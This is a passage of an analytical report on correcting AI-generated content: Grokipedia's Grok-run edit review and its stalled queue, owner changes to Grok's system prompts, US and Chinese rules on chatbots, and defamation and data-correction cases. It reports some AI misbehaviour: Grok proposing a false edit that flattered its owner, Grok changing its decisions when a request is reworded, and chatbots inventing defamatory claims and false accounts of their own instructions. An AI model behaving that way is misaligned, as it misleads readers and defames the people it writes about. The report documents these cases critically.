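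The heater company could highlight "eleven house fires" and ask for "four". In the first few months, half of all suggestions got a decision within about three minutes, according to data from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism cited in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). If the campaigners disagreed with the decision, they couldn't restore the old text themselves and would have to send Grok their own suggestion.

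The Tow Center also found that Grok accepted 70% of people's suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). By then, Grok was making more than three-quarters of all suggestions itself, apparently from trending topics and news on Musk's social network X, and it accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions.

Some of these decisions look sensible. Grok suggested adding to the biography of the Democratic politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host. It then rejected this as "minor interpersonal conflict", and many Wikipedia editors would probably have agreed. But on 31 January 2026 Grok suggested adding to Musk's biography that he had never appeared in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, although his name appeared several times in a batch released the day before.

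That suggestion was false and flattered Musk, the encyclopedia's owner. It could have come from an outdated source, so it isn't proof of favouritism. Musk had intervened in the Grok chatbot's answers before, but CJR says it is unclear how much he can affect decisions on Grokipedia.

### What a 70% acceptance rate can mean

An acceptance rate doesn't show how accurate a reviewer is. Suppose readers send in 100 suggestions, of which 70 are sound. A perfect reviewer accepts those 70. A reviewer that picks seven in ten at random also accepts about 70, but about 21 of those are unsound, and it rejects about 21 sound ones. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone would have to check a sample of suggestions against the evidence, ideally without knowing what Grok had decided, and CJR reports no such check.

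The labels in the log are little help in judging whether a suggestion was correct. DiResta and Robertson found that 97% of suggestions were tagged as updated information, and that Grok had approved 76.5% of these before April 2026. They treat the tagged suggestions as factual corrections and conclude that spam had not overwhelmed the system. But a request to change "eleven" to "four" and a request to change it back would both fit the tag, and at least one of them must be wrong.

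Grok rejects a third of its own suggestions, but that isn't reassuring either, because an error can survive all three steps when the same model writes an article, proposes a change and reviews it. Two Wikipedia editors can also share a mistake, but they are more likely to have read different things.

Grok's decisions also depended on how people asked. *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, Hart's report for the technology site The Verge, describes Grok reversing itself when a similar request was worded differently. Someone with a sound correction might benefit from a second try, as Timothy Messer-Kruse might have on Wikipedia. But a company can pay someone to write twenty versions of a request, and if Grok judges each one on its own, the company needs only one to succeed.

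### Five months without a decision

In the summer of 2026, DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. They wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted an update nobody could dispute, which said that Musk's rocket company SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Other readers had already suggested the same update, and their requests were still waiting too.

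Suggestions were stuck regardless of subject, both on the articles about leading politicians of both parties and on one about a second-division football club. On the article about ChatGPT, Grok had approved twelve suggestions on 24 April and decided none since. DiResta and Robertson then collected 225,496 suggestions from 34,519 articles and found 13,002 waiting and no decisions from the previous three months. They also compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text.

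xAI had not announced a pause. Grok's own suggestions had stopped in stages between March and mid-April, which suggests that someone was shutting the system down before readers noticed anything. One frequent contributor said that a person he took to be an xAI employee had acknowledged his complaint but couldn't tell him what was happening.

So Grokipedia's errors became entrenched without anyone refusing to correct them. The site still had an estimated 6.7 million visits in June. An analysis from March counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in other AI systems' answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. That is far fewer than Wikipedia's roughly 25 million, but a person with an inaccurate Grokipedia biography could now find the same error in a chatbot's answer and have nobody to ask for a correction.

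DiResta and Robertson also found that the log now lists some suggestions Grok had accepted as "rejected". Each suggestion is attached to the passage that the reader highlighted. After an apparent mass rewrite on 14 March, many of these passages no longer existed, and the software changed the label on accepted suggestions to "rejected", with the message "Highlighted section not found". The Tow Center's archive shows ten approved suggestions for the article on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine of them now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include the suggested changes.

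Researchers could detect this only because the Tow Center had saved the earlier log. An acceptance rate calculated from the current log will be too low, and DiResta and Robertson's 76.5% may be too low for the same reason. The public feed of edits that the Tow Center had copied is also gone, having stopped working sometime between mid-January and early March.

In late September, Grok began rechecking some articles and processing readers' suggestions again, according to *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), published on 30 September by the Turkish technology site CHIP Online. Adair, writing in November, gives the same date for the restart and calls Grokipedia "still a hot mess". Anyone who had reported the SpaceX share sale in June would have waited more than three months for an answer.

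### Which sources Grok uses

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, copied nearly all of Grokipedia within three days of its launch and compared it with Wikipedia. They found that 56% of the articles acknowledged that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and that these were very close to the originals. The rest differed more. To compare sources, the researchers used the ratings in Wikipedia's Perennial sources table:

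| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Share of citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Share of articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because Grokipedia's articles are much longer and cite about twice as many sources, which gives each article more chances to include a bad one. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* quotes a figure from Mantzarlis with the same problem, that 85.3% of Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics cite at least one generally unreliable source, compared with 53% of Wikipedia's.

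Any comparison based on Wikipedia editors' own ratings also favors Wikipedia, and Larry Sanger would reject those ratings anyway. Triedman discloses that he works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise. However, the researchers got a similar result when they repeated the comparison with scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites. By those scores, 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's went to higher-quality sites. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times, which is only about one citation in a million, while Wikipedia did not cite it at all.

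In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) classified nearly 600,000 citations by the kind of organisation behind each source. The citations came from 1,000 pairs of articles collected in September 2026. Grokipedia relied proportionally less than Wikipedia on academic work and journalism, and more on material from ordinary internet users, campaign groups and think tanks. Triedman and Mantzarlis had found more academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites, but they counted websites rather than individual works and studied an earlier version.

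Mehdizadeh and colleagues stress that they measured the type of source, not its quality. A campaign group's report can be excellent. But campaign groups and think tanks are often interested parties, and an encyclopedia that relies more on their publications is easier for them to influence.

### Further right, or further apart?

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians. They used a language classifier to estimate, for each sentence, the probability that its author supported conservatives and the probability that its author supported liberals. A biography's *lean* is its average conservative estimate minus its average liberal estimate.

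Wikipedia and Grokipedia both report, for example, that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion. Grokipedia's sentence starts with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability of a conservative author at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's.

In February 2026, Grokipedia's biography leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of the Republicans but only 53% of the Democrats. For 1,022 politicians the researchers also had a score based on votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. The difference between the encyclopedias in November followed this score:

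> Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × the politician's score

The biography of a conservative with a score of 0.5 therefore leans 0.18 further right on Grokipedia, while that of a liberal with a score of −0.5 leans 0.05 further left. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia widens the gap between left and right and does not favour a party. One possible reason they give is that the model writes about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

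Their formula supports only part of this conclusion. The 0.067 applies to everybody, so a politician in the middle also moves right, and only biographies scoring below about −0.3 move left. Grokipedia therefore stretches the spectrum and also shifts it to the right. Musk might reply that the shift corrects Wikipedia's slant. A study that compares the two encyclopedias only with each other can't show which is closer to neutral.

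Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the classifier cannot distinguish taking a side from describing a position. A biography that lists more of a senator's votes against abortion may score as more conservative even if every sentence is neutral. DeWine's sentence looks like real slant, but nobody has sorted the other sentences by hand.

The researchers found no sign that Grokipedia treats Musk's allies better. They compared 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similar races where it had not. The first group's biographies leaned slightly further right, but chance could easily have produced the difference. The politicians' biographies also changed little during the year. For those in the February sample, the average shifts were almost the same in November, after a mass rewrite and after reviewing had restarted.

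Other studies mostly agree about the direction. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of 1,394 pairs of articles, summarises earlier work which found that both encyclopedias' framing leaned left, Grokipedia's somewhat less. Hadad and colleagues found that Grok was more likely to rewrite articles in which Wikipedia's editors had recently been reverting changes. The rewritten articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories kept largely the same account of who did what to whom, but on some topics their opening sections used more language of praise or conflict.

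### The case for Grokipedia

Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, harshly criticizes Grokipedia but thinks Wikipedia could learn from it. Grokipedia has two articles about him. One merges him with a minor league baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. The other is about the right man, but Adair counted 32 errors in it despite its "fact-checked by Grok" label. Only seven were details Grok seemed to have invented.

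Adair found no errors in Wikipedia's article about him, which is 700 words long, compared with 5,600 on Grokipedia. But it dwells on trivial events, underplays important ones and contains no criticism of his work. He argues that AI is good at finding facts in obscure online sources and could add the context and balance that some Wikipedia articles lack. That would help Wikipedia's overworked editors.

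Adair has not tried to improve the Wikipedia article because of Wikipedia's conflict of interest policy, although the policy allows him to propose changes on the talk page. An encyclopedia can therefore miss good corrections by making honest people wary of offering them. Grokipedia's form doesn't have this deterrent, so anyone can submit corrections to their own biography, including people who want to make it more flattering.

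DiResta and Robertson also describe many of Grokipedia's articles as thorough and well structured, and think an AI-assisted encyclopedia could cover more people and events, particularly with humans involved. Triedman and Mantzarlis give the small example of the Canadian actress Ellen David, whose Wikipedia article lists her films in one very long sentence, while her Grokipedia article has a readable summary and a table.

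An AI reviewer might also be harder to sway by force of numbers. A piece in Quillette (2026) argued that Wikipedia's volunteer system favours activists, because it gives power to whoever has the most time and energy, and activists can rally enough supporters to win a dispute. Rallying supporters helps much less on Grokipedia if Grok decides each suggestion on its merits. But time and energy matter there too. DiResta and Robertson found that 13 people had made 42.6% of all human suggestions, while more than half of the contributors had made only one. The busiest had proposed over 8,000 corrections. Those 13 people may be enthusiasts, like many of Wikipedia's busiest editors, but Wikipedia publishes more about its editors and their changes, which makes a hidden stake easier to spot.

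Grokipedia may even have improved Wikipedia by competing with it. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe research by Leung and Strumpf on 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. Biographies that also appeared on Grokipedia later attracted more readers and more human editing, and editing rose more where the two versions differed more. However, Grokipedia had started mainly with popular subjects, some of which might have attracted more attention anyway.

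### Can a model apply Wikipedia's neutrality rule?

Even if xAI had kept the queue moving, a model would have to recognise biased sentences to make good decisions. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Seeing Like an AI*, using real Wikipedia edits. They asked three models to say which of 300 texts were biased. Half were passages that an editor had flagged as breaching Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, and half were neutral rewrites.

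The models were right 58% of the time on average, and the best result was about 64%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Giving the models the text of Wikipedia's policy or ten earlier decisions by editors made no significant difference.

The models also made different mistakes. When given no examples, GPT-3.5 labelled 83% of the texts as biased, whereas Mistral Medium labelled too many as neutral. GPT-4's errors were balanced between the two labels. A developer that switched models could therefore change which corrections passed review, even if the written rule stayed the same.

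The researchers concluded from the models' explanations that the models relied too much on simple clues, such as highly subjective adjectives. The sentence "The heaters have caused eleven house fires" has no such adjective, but it breaches the neutrality rule by stating the campaigners' count as a fact. A reviewer would need the investigators' figure to notice the breach.

People find this kind of judgment difficult too. In an earlier study that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, people who had to pick out the biased word in a sentence chose correctly only 37% of the time. That task was different, so the result can't be compared directly with the models' 64%. The answers counted as correct in the new test were also the decisions of individual Wikipedia editors, and other editors might have disagreed with some of them.

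GPT-4 did better when the researchers asked it to repair biased text. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed. But it made many other changes, including to grammar and style, although the researchers had told it to change as little as possible. The editors mostly cut words, while GPT-4 mostly added them. When people compared the two versions without knowing who had written them, 70% rated GPT-4's as more neutral and 61% as more fluent.

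Ashkinaze and colleagues thought GPT-4 had sometimes applied the policy more thoroughly than the editors. But on a disputed subject the added words are a problem, because someone has to check each one. For example, an editor might change the heater sentence to "A campaign group counts eleven house fires", and a model might add that the fires have "raised concerns among safety experts", which sounds balanced but may have no source.

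Although the paper appeared in 2026, its newest model, a preview version of GPT-4, dates from January 2024. Current models are far more capable, so the 64% is a poor guide to how well they would do. Anthropic's even-handedness scores cover newer models, but they don't measure whether a model can spot a biased sentence. Grokipedia doesn't show how well current models would do either, because xAI has its own view of which sources are reputable and did not set out to follow Wikipedia's rules.

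The test also covered only wording, which a model can judge without outside information. To judge due weight, a reviewer must find and compare sources. Sanger, who had good reason to welcome a rival to Wikipedia, thought early Grokipedia did this badly. In *Grokipedia*, his review of the site's first version, he traced several errors to bad sources. In his view, Grok lacked the judgment to doubt a source, particularly when sources contradicted one another.

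## How do owners, governments and litigants force corrections?

A reader who wants to correct Grokipedia has to get Grok to approve the change, while Elon Musk can have Grok's instructions rewritten. A government can refuse to buy a model or stop a developer from offering it, and someone a chatbot falsely calls a criminal can sue. Owners, governments and litigants don't have to convince a reviewer at the company, although a litigant may eventually have to convince a court.

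### Grok's owner

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's chief engineer blamed the change on a former OpenAI employee, Fortune (2025) reported, and the company reversed it. By April, Grok had stopped naming the two men when asked who spread the most misinformation on X, and instead answered that the largest source was difficult to identify, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). That answer is defensible, since any ranking depends on what counts as misinformation. But Musk, who owns xAI, had a stake in it, and users couldn't tell whether the answer changed because of better evidence or because the old one embarrassed him.

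On 14 May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement carried by IT-Online, xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) pointed out that this was the second time in three months that xAI had given this kind of explanation. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without authorisation.

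That July, Musk publicly demanded a change after Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was "misinformation and disinformation". He promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", one of his long-standing concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). The question has no factual answer, so Musk had some reason to object to the first reply. But his fix replaced one opinion with another, whereas a Wikipedia editor would have attributed both opinions.

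The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper tested the effect of such changes. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. By 11 July, xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had shifted left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder adds that a business version without the public prompt was more neutral, which suggests that much of the slant came from the prompt. Because the reporters were recreating old versions, their results may differ from what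 users saw at the time.

One argument for letting an owner do this is that somebody has to be responsible for the product, and if employees have slanted the model, the owner may be the only person who can overrule them quickly. Musk had criticised Grok for "parroting legacy media", a complaint similar to Larry Sanger's about Wikipedia's sources. The danger is that owners need no evidence to request a change, and the people they ask depend on them for their jobs. The February instruction was to disregard the sources about Musk, and it corrected nothing in them.

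### What US agencies may buy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It covers only the large language models that federal agencies buy. Its truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". Its ideological neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

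The order therefore leaves some room for an openly slanted model. It lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations and, where practicable, spares them from disclosing the model's weights (Federal Register, 2025). But the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma, which makes it harder to read as neutral between the parties. Vought's (2025) guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restates the principle without the example.

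Vought, who directs the White House budget office, told agencies to put the principles into new contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Vendors must supply documents about the model and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency can also ask to see the instructions for how a model responds when reliable information is contradictory or open to interpretation, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. If the vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) put this guidance into effect for that department in May 2026.

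The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, rewrote its own AI contract clause in 2026. The March draft named DEI as a prohibited dogma. The June draft dropped that reference but let the government test models with benchmarks it didn't have to reveal in advance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version also dropped the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually.

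| Federal text | What it asks of a model or vendor | Who judges compliance | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Truthful answers and no hidden ideological judgments | Agencies, under the budget office's guidance | In force |
| Budget office guidance, December 2025 | Documents, a feedback channel and contract terms that agencies can enforce | The agency buying the model | In force, and due to expire in December 2027 unless renewed |
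| GSA clause, October 2026 | Reasonable efforts towards accurate, objective answers | The government, which may run its own automated tests | In effect since 19 October, with formal rulemaking still to come |
| Pentagon guidance, October 2026 | Compliance with the executive order's two principles, using template contract language | Pentagon staff who buy AI | In use, and tailored to each purchase |

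The GSA clause gives the government broad discretion despite its softer wording. Officials can test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor they choose, and can suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. The original principles remain mandatory at the Pentagon, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

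A government, like any customer, may specify what it wants to buy, and it has good reason not to want a model that slants its answers to civil servants. The truth-seeking principle is also close to how a careful editor would handle conflicting sources. But "neutral" has no agreed definition, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's attempts to measure political bias showed. The American privacy group EPIC and its partners warned that undefined standards in one of the GSA drafts could push developers to adjust their models to suit whichever administration is in power. Those adjustments could also reach other users, since a developer may not want to maintain a separate model for the government.

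An undefined standard also lets officials overlook problems with a model they like. A group of civil society organisations warned the budget office that Grok broke the executive order, citing its "white genocide" answers and others that cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) found in March that agencies had kept expanding their use of Grok, which was available on a Pentagon platform with more than three million users. Hickok, whose own organisation signed the warning, also objects that vendors evaluate their own models and receive the complaints about them. Her criticism is in tension with EPIC's, because stricter enforcement would give more power to the officials whom EPIC doesn't trust to define neutrality.

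### What China allows developers to offer

In China the state controls whether a developer can offer a chatbot to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image, along with false and harmful information. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model (for example, by training it further) and report the matter. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

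A technical standard from 2024 turned these rules into tests. Developers must test their model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of ones it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions on another list, which includes some about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse political questions instead of giving approved answers.

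People abroad saw the results in January 2025, when DeepSeek's chatbot became popular and users found that it would not discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Some of the rules, such as those against discrimination and those requiring accuracy, would be reasonable anywhere. But on a question like Tiananmen, the government has a stake in the answer and also decides what counts as false, so a developer with excellent evidence has nobody independent to show it to. Under this system, officials can reject a domestic model until its answers change, whereas state media can sway a foreign model only through its training data.

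### Robby Starbuck against Meta and Google

A litigant's claim goes before a judge who has no stake in the answer. In April 2025 Robby Starbuck, a conservative American activist, sued Meta because its chatbot had repeatedly said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He denied taking part. Meta settled that August, according to Duffy in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*.

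Under the settlement, Starbuck became a consultant to Meta's Product Policy team. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* says his task was to help reduce both invented statements and political bias. He knew first-hand the harm invented statements can do, and a consultant can only advise. But his lawsuit concerned a false statement about where he had been on one day, while the settlement gave him a say in how Meta's AI handles politics generally. It is as if the heater company had disproved the figure of eleven fires and then joined the team that decides how the chatbot describes product safety. Campaigners who disagree with Starbuck but have no defamation claim did not get the same opportunity.

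He sued Google that October over 22 statements its AI had produced since August, including that he had been accused of raping a minor and had shot a man in the leg. Google told the court that he had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone who was misled, according to *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025). Google did not claim that the statements were true.

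On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Both sides had agreed, for the purposes of Google's motion, that Starbuck was a public figure, so he will have to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the people responsible knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The ruling relies largely on Starbuck's warnings. He had complained publicly in December 2023, and an employee who tried to help him wrote two months later that she had been unsuccessful and had resigned. His two letters reached Google's legal department on or after 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 statements dates from 14 August.

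Adams reasoned that the letters might have identified the same false statements and reached people who could have stopped the statements but did nothing, which would be evidence of malice. The court had not seen the letters, but at this stage Starbuck only had to show that this was possible. He will later need clear and convincing evidence, and some of what he has now looks weak. He relies on a claim by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Chatbots don't normally have access to such records, so the number may also be made up.

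OpenAI won an earlier case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in a Georgia court in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist didn't believe it, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known the answer would probably be false. Adams distinguished the case partly because the Georgia court ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, and partly because Starbuck says he warned Google beforehand.

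If that reasoning survives, ignoring a specific warning about a false statement becomes costly. This would help someone a chatbot wrongly calls a fraudster who has no newspaper article to prove otherwise. But the cheapest response for a company may be to stop its chatbot from mentioning the person at all. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had described him as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped expose. By late 2024, ChatGPT was cutting off its answers when it reached his name. That protects Hood from the falsehood, but it also hides his role in exposing the scandal.

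### The European right to accurate data

European Union law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected without proving malice or damage to their reputation. National data protection authorities judge complaints and can impose fines. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block the information but not correct it.

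The group filed a second, more serious complaint in Norway in March 2025. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his children, in a story that included his real home town and the correct number of children. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI gave it web search, but the group argued that the falsehood might still be in the model. The complaint therefore also concerns whether the law requires only a correct answer or also requires developers to remove the falsehood from the model's weights. Developers can edit individual facts only poorly, so if the law does require removal, they might be unable to show that they had complied.

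The EU's highest court has ruled on what evidence people need to get information corrected or removed, though not in cases about chatbots. In a 2022 case about Google's search results, it held that people who want links to false information removed must show that a significant part of the information is manifestly inaccurate. They need to supply only the evidence that can reasonably be expected of them, and they don't have to win a lawsuit first. The search engine doesn't have to investigate the facts itself. In March 2025, in a case about a Hungarian refugee register, the court ruled that an authority may ask for reasonable proof that an entry on a person's gender is wrong, but may not demand proof of surgery.

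This standard suits errors that a single document may disprove, such as a wrong birth date or an invented murder conviction. It would not let a politician remove an accurate but unflattering account of a disputed decision, because nothing in the account would be manifestly false.

### A false statement and an unwelcome description

Starbuck's case includes complaints of both kinds. Evidence can settle whether he was at the Capitol on 6 January. He also objected that Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, had linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. A claim that the two men had met would be easy to check, but "linked" is too vague to check in the same way. Claims Journal (2026) mentions a third complaint, that Bard had offered arguments for Starbuck's execution. A developer has good reason to prevent that, but an argument is not a factual statement that can be corrected.

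Duffy describes him as an "anti-DEI agitator", while the Delaware ruling, following his complaint, calls him a "filmmaker, journalist, and activist". He might reasonably prefer the court's description, but no document could prove Duffy's false. His right to a correction about the Capitol would therefore not support a request that Meta change such a label. No document could settle the Missouri Attorney General's objection to chatbots ranking Trump last on antisemitism either, because a ranking depends on how one weighs different actions.

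The heater company's request falls between the two. There is no finding on seven of the fires, so the figure of eleven is unproven but not provably false. In an American defamation case about a matter of public concern, the company would usually have to prove the figure false, which would be hard now that it has bought back the burnt heaters. It could still insist that the chatbot not attribute the figure to the investigators, because their reports disprove that. It would have no comparable basis for insisting that the chatbot say "no established safety problem".

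### What published instructions reveal

If xAI publishes an instruction, outsiders can sometimes see which kind of correction it is. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that in July 2025 xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". That instruction changes how Grok treats a whole class of sources rather than correcting a particular fact. Fortune (2025) reported that Lucas Hansen, a programmer at CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI to the public, attributed Grok's rightward shift to a prompt change. Anyone with the old and new prompts can also repeat the kind of test the *Times* ran.

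But a published prompt does not show who asked for a change. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI did not reveal who had changed the prompt after the May incident. Grok's replies to users included the claim that its instructions were to treat the genocide as real, but a model can generate a false account of its own prompt. The published prompt may also be incomplete. When Grok generated praise of Hitler that July, xAI blamed outdated instructions in a separate piece of code. A change made through training would not appear in any prompt.

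Governments have begun to demand fuller records, but mostly for their own use. Under the GSA clause, a contractor has seven days to tell the government about a change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. Users outside the government get no such notice, and Hickok complains that the public can't see most of what vendors disclose to agencies.

Full publication would also hurt some of the people corrections are meant to protect. An instruction not to call Holmen a murderer would repeat the accusation to everyone who read the log. A developer could leave out Holmen's name and record only that it had removed a false criminal accusation after seeing a court document. Readers would then have to trust the developer's summary, and an owner could use the same words to describe a change made for his own benefit.

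Even a complete and accurate log can be hard to interpret. Suppose the heater company persuades a developer to add the instruction "Prefer official investigators to campaign groups on questions of product safety". The instruction mentions neither the company nor the heaters, and many careful editors would agree with it. Readers of the log would have reason to test how it affected the answer about the fires only if they knew who had asked for it and who had bought the seven burnt heaters.

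## Can a voting rule withstand organised raters?

A developer that does not want its owner or staff to settle disputed facts could let users vote on the answers. Preference feedback already works roughly like a vote, and Hillel and colleagues showed that a small number of malicious ratings can shift a model. The result depends partly on how the developer counts the ratings.

Suppose 100,000 people rate a chatbot's answers, with 1 for thumbs up and −1 for thumbs down, and the developer averages the ratings. Only 20 of them have rated the answer about the gas heaters, 16 up and four down, so its average is 0.60. The heater company then asks 30 employees to mark it down, and the average falls to −0.36. The employees are 0.03% of the raters, but they cast 60% of the votes on this answer because almost no one else rated it.

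Taking the median (the middle rating) doesn't help, since it drops from 1 to −1. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, point out that if no honest person has rated an item, a single malicious rater controls its median. They propose a rule that limits each person's influence:

> score = the *z* that minimises *z*² ÷ 2*L* + the sum of |*z* − each rating|

The first term pulls the score towards zero and the second pulls it towards the median. No single rater can move the score by more than *L*. If *L* is 0.01, the heater answer scores 0.12 before the employees vote and −0.18 afterwards. The swing is about a third as large as with the average, but the employees still turn the score negative. The limit also applies to honest raters, so the 20 ordinary users could not have raised the score above 0.20 even if they had all agreed.

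### How Community Notes looks for agreement

*Bridging* means counting approval for more when it comes from people who usually disagree with one another. The best-known example is Community Notes, on Musk's social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes the code and the ratings. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula at its core:

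> predicted rating = *μ* + *i*_u + *i*_n + *f*_u × *f*_n

Here *μ* is a general mean, *i*_u is the rater's leniency and *i*_n is the note's quality. The last term multiplies the rater's position on an axis by the note's position on the same axis. The software chooses the values that best reproduce all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The axis has no preset meaning. Raters who tend to rate notes alike are placed close together on it, and their positions usually match their political orientation.

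In an invented case, 100 people each rate the same two notes about the heaters. Note A says that investigators blamed the heaters for four fires and reached no finding on seven others. Note B says that the heaters caused eleven fires. One camp of raters, at −0.5 on the axis, tends to side with campaigners, and the other, at 0.5, tends to side with companies. For every rater, the general mean plus leniency is 0.3.

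| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the camp at −0.5 | 40 of 50 | 90 of 90 |
| Helpful ratings from the camp at 0.5 | 40 of 50 | 0 of 10 |
| Plain average | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Quality, *i*_n | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Position, *f*_n | 0 | −1.0 |

Note B has the higher average, but its quality is only 0.20. Its position of −1.0 adds 0.5 to its predicted rating in the first camp and subtracts 0.5 in the second, which accounts for the whole difference between the camps. Another 900 supporters from the first camp would not change this quality score. Both camps like note A equally, so all of its support counts as quality rather than position.

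*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the current thresholds. A note needs a quality of at least 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5, so X would show A but not B. It also needs to meet other conditions, including at least four helpful ratings from each side of the axis.

The table leaves out the penalty, which works as if every note began with about nine extra ratings that add nothing to its quality:

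> quality = quality without the penalty × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 8.97)

Note A passes with a quality of 0.46 from 100 ratings, but with 30 equally favourable ratings its quality would be 0.38 and it would have to wait. This protects against a handful of early votes but holds back notes that few people see. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 waiting notes that met every other condition of X's main scoring model, and found that a third would pass if they kept getting ratings like the ones they already had. Many will never get those ratings, since 44% of the older notes in that third had received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

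### Accurate, but late and usually unseen

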